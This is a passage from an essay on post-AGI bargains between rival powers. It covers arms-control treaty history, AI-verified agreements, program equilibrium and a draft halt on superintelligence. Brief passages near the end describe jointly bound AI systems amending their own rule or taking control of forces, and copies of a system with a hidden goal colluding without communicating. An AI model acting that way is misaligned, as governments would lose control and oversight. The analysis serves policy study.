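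Moorhouse gives a numerical example of the bargain in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Each side holds 10 units. If they race, the winner will control 10,000 and the loser will fall to 1. Both sides value resources logarithmically and agree on the odds of winning. At even odds, racing is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an equal split would give each 5,000.

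| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Share of the total left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

*Moorhouse's example, in units out of 10,000*

Waiting makes the bargain worse on average. If the odds are even today and will be nine to one next year, the share left to bargain over will fall from 98% to 60%, whichever side pulls ahead. Moorhouse shows that waiting worsens the bargain on average from any starting odds, provided both sides learn the same things and update their estimates sensibly. The side that is ahead has some reason to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share for signing now.

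Agreement about the odds matters much less when value is logarithmic than when it is linear. In Moorhouse's example, two equally optimistic powers could find a split they would both accept unless each put its own chance of winning above about 92%. If value were linear and racing itself wasted nothing, they could not agree once their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 100%, so leaders who each thought they had a 55% chance would race.

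Once one side has won, it has no reason to honour the bargain, which is an extreme commitment problem. An equal split gives the winner 5,000 units, and breaking its promise gives it 10,000. On the logarithmic scale, that is a gain from 3.7 to 4. The winner would therefore keep its promise if breaking it carried about an 8% chance of losing nearly everything, whereas a winner with linear value would need a 50% chance. But a winner with a decisive lead would face no such risk unless the powers had arranged one beforehand.

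One way for two powers to keep a deal is to grow in proportion, so that neither ever gets a decisive lead, and to retaliate against small breaches while they still can. Moorhouse doubts that this balance would survive if a power could secretly build the technology needed to break away. He also suggests that the two powers jointly build an impartial force strong enough to uphold the deal. He is fairly unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

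### Fixing the shares or keeping options open

A bargain that has to be made early conflicts with the purpose of a long reflection, which is to decide late. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) warns that committing now to one vision of the future would be a great mistake, because people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* goes further and argues that people should first end the period of acute danger and only then make lasting decisions.

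Moorhouse takes seriously the danger of deciding too early. His example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, so a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A government that does not yet understand what a galaxy is worth could make a similar mistake for everyone it represents.

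He still favours an early bargain between great powers, because refusing one is also a lasting decision and could leave everything to a single autocrat. He would limit the risk of deciding too early with safeguards, such as letting a trusted future AI model cancel a deal that was foolish when the parties made it, capping how much anyone can sign away, and settling who owns resources but not how they may use them.

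A promise of minimum shares would fit a long reflection best. At even odds in Moorhouse's example, guaranteeing each side 2% would satisfy both, and the reflection could decide what happened to the other 96%. At the same odds, two powers that valued resources linearly would each demand half, minus whatever they expected to lose by racing, which would leave little for the reflection to decide.

A bargain that expires would also keep options open. Moorhouse considers one that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end. But if one side is stronger by then, the new terms will favor it. The agreement could therefore cause the race it was meant to prevent, as both sides try to improve their position before the talks.

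Moorhouse says these deals leave nobody else worse off. That is doubtful if two states divide the resources of space between them, because the other 191 members of the United Nations would lose any say in the matter. Those able to launch would have a strong reason to do so before the agreement took effect. To pass the coverage test, the bargain would have to give a share to everyone who could break it.

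### Rank and fear

The examples so far assume that a power cares only about how much it gets, but political scientists argued for years over whether states care more about getting ahead of one another. Joseph Grieco (1988) held that a state judges a deal by U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds the gap. If a deal brings one power 4 billion units and the other 6 billion, the first power's U is 4 − 2k billion, and it refuses if k is above 2. With the same k, it would also refuse a deal worth 4 units to itself and 6 to the other, so abundance doesn't change its answer.

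An equal split would remove the gap, but a power that is ahead today would see it as a loss of rank. Drexler suggests letting everyone become richer while keeping the same ranking, so that billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy a power that wants to keep its place but not one that wants to rise. Some wants are also purely competitive. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention people who might want more galaxy-sized artworks than their rivals, and only one side can have more.

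Duncan Snidal (1991) argued that concern about rank matters much less as the number of states grows. A state that gains slightly less than its partner in one deal may still move ahead of all the states outside the deal. This is reassuring for ordinary trade, but a pact against irreversible actions has to include every capable power, so no capable rival is left outside it to overtake. Snidal also accepted that the concern remains strong when there are only two powers, as there could be in a race between the United States and China.

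Robert Powell (1991) explained the concern with relative gains without assuming that states value rank. In his model, states care only about what they end up with. If war would bring an attacker only small losses, a rival could use its larger gain to conquer them later, so they refuse deals that favour it. If the losses would be large enough, they accept those deals. Defence dominance could therefore encourage restraint more than extra wealth would, at least among powers whose main worry is conquest.

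A power with logarithmic value would race only if it strongly feared losing its share. In the earlier choice, the guaranteed 20% scores 9.3 and racing scores 2, so the power would accept the share as long as it had a better than 22% chance of keeping it. With linear value, any doubt about keeping the share would make racing the better option, provided the race wasted no resources. A power that cared only about survival would choose whichever course gave it the better chance of surviving, regardless of the prize.

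Drexler proposes addressing fear by using AI to build weapons and security systems that are truly defensive, so that one side's protection does not alarm the other. Each side would still have to convince its rivals that its systems had no offensive use.

### Whether wealth has brought peace

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that rising incomes make war less likely, citing the political scientist Erik Gartzke. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke argued that economic development gives neighbouring states less reason to fight over land, because conquest adds little to a modern economy. He also argued that development helps states project force farther from home. The second effect may matter more for interstellar launches, since stars would be new territory and reaching them would take a very rich economy.

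Studies disagree about whether trade prevents conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) found that between 1950 and 1985, pairs of states that depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that extensive dependence went with more disputes between 1870 and 1938. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) offered a partial explanation. Trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with other countries makes it more likely, because each can replace what it would lose. A power whose AI systems and robots could make everything it needed at home would lose even less by breaking with the others, so the technology that made it rich could also remove one of its reasons for keeping the peace.

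The prospect of abundance has not yet stopped the race for advanced AI. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that only money and physical limits constrained the competition between the two superpowers, and that there was little sign of an arms control agreement. Their leaders may want unlimited shares, distrust one another's promises, or not expect a thousandfold expansion at all. The last explanation would do the least damage to Drexler's case, because he says in a 2024 article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that the prospect can change incentives only if people understand it in advance.

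In his talk, Drexler proposed that unofficial groups draft agreements now, so that governments have something to adopt when they are forced to take the technology seriously. If disbelief in the growth is the main obstacle, racing should become less attractive as the growth becomes visible. But by then it may also be clearer who will win the race, and in Moorhouse's model the gains from a bargain shrink as the odds become more lopsided.

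## What treaties between rival powers have and have not held

Any bargain over the distant future would need a treaty to back it. For about a century, rival powers have made treaties in which each side gave up something it could have built, deployed or claimed, and the record of those treaties is the best available evidence of how long such promises last.

### Warships, a continent and outer space

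In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and stopped almost all building of new ones for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the five governments didn't need any, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers would notice. Small breaches could escape notice but hardly mattered.

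After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the powers competed in building cruisers, whose numbers they did not limit until 1930. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building a battleship nearly twice as large as the treaty had allowed.

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries including the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1959, has lasted much longer. It forbids military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and sets aside the territorial claims of seven countries without settling them. Any country with a vote under the treaty can send observers to any station at any time. Britain and Argentina, whose Antarctic claims overlap, fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and both stayed in the treaty. Leaving is also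 unusually hard, because a member can do so only if an amendment approved by a review conference fails to take effect within two years, and it must then give two years' notice.

However, Antarctica has so far held little that anyone badly wants. Mining there would cost far more than mining elsewhere, and the members banned it in a 1991 protocol. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can accept inspectors who may go anywhere, but weaker evidence that they would leave alone something as valuable as a star system.

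Besides territorial claims, the Outer Space Treaty, modeled on the Antarctic Treaty, bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on other worlds. It also bans military bases on the Moon. Members may visit one another's stations on the Moon, but nobody has built one, and nobody has a right to inspect a satellite in orbit. As far as anyone knows, no state has put a nuclear weapon into orbit, though the Soviet Union came close. From 1969 to 1983 it kept missiles that could fly part of an orbit before coming down, and the treaty did not clearly cover them.

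In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (2026), the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan doubt that the treaty can restrain its members for much longer. It relies on goodwill, with no real enforcement and no definitive way to settle disputes. The United States made more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, while its government was yielding to the companies it is supposed to supervise. Latecomers to the Moon must also avoid interfering with operations already there, so the first to arrive can take the best sites. Barentine and Venkatesan raise the possibility that major powers already have nuclear weapons in orbit, though they call this speculative at best. They still consider the treaty the best option available.

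The Outer Space Treaty also leaves out most of the weapons that states now want to use in space. Koplow (2021), in *Apes on a Treadmill in Space*, counts 61 anti-satellite weapon tests by the United States, Russia and China, compared with 1,790 nuclear tests by the same countries. Talks to limit anti-satellite weapons from 1977 to 1979 failed, and states have concluded no major space treaty since. China ended an informal pause in destructive tests in 2007 by shooting down one of its own satellites. Koplow thinks there is still time for a ban, because there have been relatively few tests and nobody has used these weapons in combat. The treaty therefore seems to restrain the few things it names and little else. Its ban on territorial claims, the part most relevant to a long reflection, has never faced a serious test because nobody can yet hold territory in space.

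### A ban that one side broke from the start

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention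 took effect. In the earlier example of two powers with a temptation of 5, the prospect of discovery after 17 years would deter only a power with a discount factor of at least 0.96.

Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspectors might have exposed its drug companies' commercial secrets and its work on defences against biological weapons.

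### Missiles and warheads

The superpowers first agreed to limit long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). They froze the number of missile launchers for five years and, in the separate Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, sharply limited missile defences. Each side used satellites to check on the other. A similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference largely to better satellites. The freeze did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile. Brookings (2016) concluded that Cold War arms control did little to limit the number of weapons the superpowers deployed, although the contacts it fostered were useful.

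The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because the missiles were small and sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar. The two sides agreed on much narrower access. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether each missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Russia later deployed a missile that broke the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

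The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009, cut long-range weapons and provided for extensive inspections. By the time of Perkovich's *No Losers*, the United States and Russia had reduced their stockpiles from about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 each. These reductions are the best evidence that rivals can reverse an arms race, though most came after the Cold War had ended.

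Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms treaties and the United States to withdraw from them. The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, then corrected the violation. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when Russia was complying with it, because it wanted defences against smaller states' missiles. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, the Clinton administration had already tried and failed to amend the treaty for a similar purpose. Russia responded to the US withdrawal by leaving START II, which had not yet taken effect.

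New START, the last of the series, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. As Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* reports, the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending more than half a century in which the two countries limited and monitored each other's strategic weapons.

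Nothing binding has replaced New START. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When that period ended, Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits and that Washington had declined to discuss the offer, preferring a better agreement that included China. Russia also wants future talks to take account of the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

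On 19 November the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains no limits on weapons, and Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, notes that it sets no deadline or format for negotiations. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, explains that China, with more than 600 warheads, still expects the United States and Russia, with more than 5,000 each, to make large cuts first. Two governments could once agree on limits between themselves, but a successor treaty might need the consent of three or even five.

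### Why inspection is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman begin with the puzzle Fearon found in war. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should be able to agree on the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money. They rarely do, and fear of cheating does not fully explain why, because a state with nothing to hide could let inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

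Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or to win an arms race. Suppose a state would gain 10 by arming undetected and lose 40 if caught. It would expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection exceeded 20%. Suppose also that the inspecting state values the agreement at 12 and a surprise attack at 5 without inspections, and that the inspections needed for each ten-point rise in the chance of detection reveal enough to add 2 to the value of an attack. It would prefer to attack once the chance of detection exceeded 35%, so any chance between 20% and 35% would keep both sides in the agreement. If the weapons sat beside more valuable secrets, so that each ten-point rise added 5, the inspecting state would prefer to attack above 14%, and no level of inspection would work.

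Intelligence from spies or satellites can sometimes be enough to verify a treaty without inspections, as spying was for limits on battleships between the world wars. Governments could not limit air and land forces this way in that period, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it.

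Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion in 2003.

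Coe and Vaynman argue that intrusive enough inspections could have satisfied the United States, and that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse them if they had not endangered Saddam. Their evidence that such inspections were practical comes partly from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. But a country is much easier to inspect after its government has fallen. Iraq also had reason to doubt that good behavior would ever get the United States to lift sanctions, so better inspections might not have been enough.

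Coe and Vaynman measure the cost of failing to reach agreements rather than how often rivals reach them. They calculate that the three arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Perkovich notes that only two of the nine nuclear powers have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals. A wider comparison in War on the Rocks suggests that states can reach agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which hostility matters less than what inspections would reveal.

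The theory explains why states make few agreements better than it explains why agreements end. Both sides accepted inspections under New START for years, and the treaty still lapsed. Perkovich puts more weight on domestic politics, especially in the United States, where compromise with an adversary can hurt a leader at home more than it helps abroad.

Coe and Vaynman's model always allows an agreement when transparency doesn't threaten security, however tempting cheating is. This is encouraging for a ban on interstellar launches, since inspectors could watch a large launcher in space without learning much about a country's armies. However, the model assumes that a cheater makes only modest progress between checks, which would not be true of a power with a finished Dyson swarm.

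Another obstacle, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*, is that states want to limit a weapon without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Coe and Vaynman point out that the powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and that such a ban would have been easy to verify but very costly. A ban on all large solar collectors in space would involve the same tradeoff.

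### Whether states ban only what they do not want

A treaty can look effective because of who joins it. Suppose 80 of 100 states have little interest in a weapon and each have a 2% chance of building it, while the other 20 want it and each have a 50% chance. If 76 of the first group and four of the second join a treaty that changes nobody's behaviour, about 4% of members would build the weapon, compared with 40% of the states outside.

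A similar problem arises because states may choose to ban weapons they have little use for. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before he signed the convention against them. A 1971 treaty bans nuclear weapons on the seabed, where nobody had much reason to put them. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including military advantage, so a state may sign because it expects a limit to hurt its rival more than itself. Governments also often win domestic support for a treaty by funding weapons it does not cover. Perkovich notes that the MX missile, which the United States intended partly as a bargaining chip, stayed in service for about 20 years.

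Researchers try to separate a treaty's effect from its members' prior willingness to comply by comparing members with similar states that did not join. Jana von Stein (2005) found that much of the apparent effect of an International Monetary Fund rule against currency restrictions was due to the kind of country that accepted it. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) matched similar countries to study the same rule and concluded that the commitment itself still mattered. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) accounted for states' general willingness to join treaties and found that the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

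These methods need many countries, so they are little help with an agreement between two or three great powers. There, the best clue is what the parties do when the agreement ends. The United States tested a missile that the INF Treaty would have banned 16 days after it left, and it began installing missile interceptors in Alaska two years after it left the ABM Treaty. Japan started building its giant battleship within a year of the end of the naval treaties. These treaties had evidently held back governments that wanted to act, at least for a time. It is much less clear that, without the treaties against them, anyone would now have nuclear weapons in orbit or military bases in Antarctica.

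### Restraint without a treaty

No treaty among the nuclear powers forbids them to use nuclear weapons in war, yet none of them has done so since 1945. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral norm explains much of this restraint. Deterrence alone cannot easily explain why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, or fought Iraq in 1991, without using nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. The norm was already strong enough in 1953 that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed they somehow had to destroy it.

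Sceptics think leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons mostly out of prudence. The weapons were often of little use against the targets available, and using them might have drawn in another nuclear power or encouraged more countries to build them. Surveys also suggest the public's aversion to nuclear use is weak. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. Fewer than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to succeed as a conventional one, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino (2017), nearly 60% approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid the loss of 20,000 American soldiers in an invasion.

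How leaders would behave matters more, and they may take the consequences more seriously than people answering a survey. But we cannot conclude from the record that the norm is strong. If the chance of nuclear use had been 0.85% every year, the odds of no use in the 81 years since Nagasaki would have been about even. At that rate, the chance of no use in 1,000 years would be about 0.02%.

A long record of not using a weapon might weaken some kinds of restraint. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the longer states have nuclear weapons without using them, the harder it becomes to generate the concern that motivated Cold War negotiators. A taboo would probably be harder to build around irreversible actions than around nuclear weapons, because Hiroshima showed people what they would be preventing, while launching a probe to another star would harm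 nobody that day.

### The record against a thousand years

| Treaty | In force | Main means of checking | What happened | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Spies and newspapers | Japan withdrew | Two years |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1961 to now | Open inspection | Has held | No ordinary exit |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 to now | Almost none in orbit | No known breach of its ban on nuclear weapons | One year |
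| SALT I launcher freeze | 1972–1977 | Satellites | Expired | Six months |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Satellites | United States withdrew | Six months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 to now | None | Soviet Union cheated from the start | Three months |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Inspections until 2001 | Russia cheated, United States withdrew | Six months |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Inspections | Expired | Six months |
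| New START | 2011–2026 | Inspections until 2020 | Russia suspended it, then it expired | Three months |

Parties seriously broke, left or suspended five of these nine treaties. Together the nine have been in force for about 284 years, an average of one failure every 57 years. At that rate, a treaty would have about an 84% chance of lasting ten years, a 17% chance of lasting a century and a one in 50 million chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the failure rate would have to be about 170 times lower.

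Nine well-known treaties are a small sample, and the failures differ in seriousness. The United States left the ABM Treaty lawfully, and Russia could respond by keeping more missiles. The Antarctic and Outer Space treaties have the best records, but they are weak evidence of what careful design can achieve. They have been in force for a combined 124 years, and even if each had a 0.56% chance of failing per year, there would be an even chance that neither had failed. At that rate, a treaty would have about a 0.4% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Both treaties also ban things that few states have wanted to do.

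Most of the nine treaties allowed a party to leave with a year's notice or less. A short notice period does little harm when what the treaty forbids takes a long time to build. A battleship took several years to build, so Japan's rivals had time to respond. A power that already had a Dyson swarm could give three months' notice and then launch in an afternoon. A treaty against launches would have to cover the swarm's collectors too, or require any member that wanted to leave to dismantle its collectors first.

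## Agreements that AI systems verify or carry out

If a treaty required its members to dismantle their solar collectors before leaving, somebody would have to confirm that they had done so and check every other member in the meantime, possibly for centuries. AI could make this checking easier and less intrusive, and might also help negotiate the terms and carry them out.

### What AI could add to a treaty

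Human analysts can examine only a small part of the data from satellites, power meters and customs records, while AI systems could examine nearly all of it. Suppose a system checks 10,000 industrial sites once a day. If it wrongly flags one check in 10,000, inspectors will face about one false alarm a day. If it wrongly flags one in a million, they will face three or four a year, few enough for people to visit each flagged site before anyone retaliates.

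An AI inspector that reports only a verdict could help even more. Two governments could build the system together, let it examine a factory in full, allow it to report only whether the factory complies, and then erase its memory. Under the INF Treaty, a sensor that sorted missiles at a factory gate did a simple version of this job.

Such an inspector would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between transparency and security. In the earlier example, inspection near valuable secrets failed because each ten-point rise in the chance of detection added 5 to the value of a surprise attack. If an AI inspector leaked a tenth as much, each rise would add 0.5. An attack would then be worth only 10 to the inspecting state even if detection were certain, less than the 12 that the agreement is worth. The inspector's verdicts would still leak some information. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no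 answers can pick out one location among a million, so the treaty would have to fix the questions in advance.

AI mediators could also help when governments hold private information, which Fearon blames for some wars. In 1904 Japan could not explain its plan of attack to Russia without ruining it. Both governments could have shown their plans to an AI mediator that reported only each side's odds of winning. Russia would have had to believe that the mediator was competent and that Japan had shown it the real plan.

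In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. A ruler who ordered a launch that broke the treaty would need people or other machines to carry it out. This restraint would grow stronger as agents took over more of the country's industry and army, because fewer people would know how to replace them. If retraining the agents took a government six months, and the other powers noticed at once, the treaty would in effect have an unavoidable six-month notice period.

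The agents would have to interpret the treaty as well as obey it. If it bans settlements beyond the solar system, for example, they might have to decide whether a government may launch a research probe that carries a small factory. Each government would be tempted to train its agents to interpret the treaty in its favour, so the parties might need a common set of test cases and a court for cases the set doesn't cover. The agents would also need a way to recognise a genuine amendment, since a forged one could release all of them from the treaty at once.

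### Programs that read each other's code

Patience supports restraint only if the parties expect to meet again. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that computer programs can cooperate even in a game played only once.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each power could submit a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other and then chooses. Suppose both powers submit a program that holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then hold back and receive 3. If one power submitted anything else, the other's program would defect and the first power would receive at most 1, so neither gains by switching. This result doesn't depend on future interaction, so it holds even if both powers have a discount factor of zero. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for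 such games.

This program is brittle, because one extra space in the text would make it defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a more tolerant program, which holds back outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. The 1% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, since the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. A power that always defects against this program receives only 1.04 on average.

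Both designs assume that each program reads the code that will actually run. Suppose a cheat submits a decoy, and the other side exposes decoys with probability d before it acts. Cheating then yields 5(1−d) + d on average, so honesty is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more. In general, d must be at least (T−R)/(T−P). This is the same fraction that δ had to reach in the repeated game when others noticed a breach after one period, so inspecting code can replace patience but must meet an equally strict standard. With a temptation of 100, the inspectors would have to expose 98% of decoys.

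The program must also control everything its owner could do. A treaty program that ran nine launch sites would not restrain a government that ran a tenth by hand. The owner must be unable to change the program after the other side has read it. Each side must be able to tell from the code how the program will behave. Nobody can do this for today's AI systems, because their behaviour comes from billions or trillions of learned numbers.

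Checking that two such systems are identical is much easier than understanding either, so Tennenholtz's brittle program might be the more practical one. Rival powers could run exact copies of a system they had tested together, but any flaw would then affect all of them at once. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium in the theory, so the powers would still have to agree on which programs to submit.

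### Whether jointly bound AI systems amount to a singleton

Five powers whose AI systems all refused to launch would form a singleton only on a loose definition, much like the ten powers in the earlier treaty example. The arrangement is a common rule as long as each power's system enforces only the agreed ban and leaves all other decisions to its government.

An agreement that AI systems carry out could turn into command by those systems without anyone intending it. If the systems could amend the rule by agreement among themselves, the power to decide would pass from five governments to one group of machines. The same would happen if they took over enough forces to stop any government from withdrawing, and then used those forces for other purposes. A rule that the five governments can change together is much safer for a long reflection than one that only their machines can change. However,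 a rule that governments can easily change also protects less against a bad government, and that protection might matter most after a coup in one country.

If five powers each ran a copy of the same AI system, and that system had a hidden goal, the copies could act together without communicating. The powers would then have one agent while believing they had five.

### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

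Most of the proposals so far are sketches, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic, has published a complete draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. The draft concerns one technology and contains little about settling other stars, but superintelligence could make most of the other irreversible actions possible.

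The draft limits training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No restriction |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale would be dangerous.

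Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100, a chip that AI companies use for training, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. A hidden cluster of 1,600 H100s would reach the upper threshold in a week, so the scheme depends on finding clusters of that size.

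Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips as they left the factories. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices on the chips themselves. Washington and Beijing could each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

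A breach would bring sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if these failed. This threat is credible against most countries but much less credible against the United States or China, the only initial members of the Executive Council that would govern the agreement. Those two would balance each other, while everyone else would face something like a joint hegemon. The arrangement resembles the superpower bargain that Coe and Vaynman see behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

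The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, which might take decades. The Council would presumably judge when they had. A member convinced that it had already solved them would have a strong reason to resume work before the others.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might gain perhaps a couple of years. Partial agreements gain little time on these estimates because the outcome depends on the least restrained developer. The drawbacks they list for the proposed agreement include lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information and some added risk of authoritarian rule. In late 2025 they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient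 if governments adopted it at once, but they saw no political will to do so.

### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan combines a verified slowdown with openness about research and widely spread capability. The group recommends it but does not predict that it will happen.

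These features would shift some of the checking from inspectors to rival scientists. Inspectors have to infer what a secret laboratory is doing from indirect evidence such as its electricity use, whereas scientists who can read its research may notice when results stop appearing or are inconsistent. The openness would have to include the projects that governments most want to hide, so it would still require some inspection.

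Spreading capability would also reduce what a breach could gain. Suppose one project secretly runs at three times the agreed pace for six months. It would then be ahead by a year's worth of progress at the agreed pace. Rivals who had been level with it could reach the same point in four months by tripling their own pace, so the breach might lead to a short sprint but no permanent advantage. Rivals who had started three years behind would need 16 months, which might be too long. But this response would end the slowdown for everyone, and spreading capability leaves more actors able to break the agreement.

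In the scenario, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even though governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. If one of two equal powers grew at 70% a year and the other at 60%, the faster would be 1.8 times as large after a decade. The powers would therefore also need some protection against shifts in relative strength.

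A reader's comment under AI Futures Project's announcement questions the plan's politics. The plan seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will accept that a race to superintelligence is under way and that it should shape their dealings with China. The commenter argues that a government that believed this might take over the AI companies. That could make a treaty easier to enforce, since fewer actors would need to comply, but it would also give whoever held office control of the technology.

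A ten-year halt is modest by historical standards. At the failure rate of the nine earlier treaties, an agreement would have an 84% chance of lasting ten years and about a 59% chance of lasting thirty. But the new agreement would forbid something its members might want much more than battleships.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

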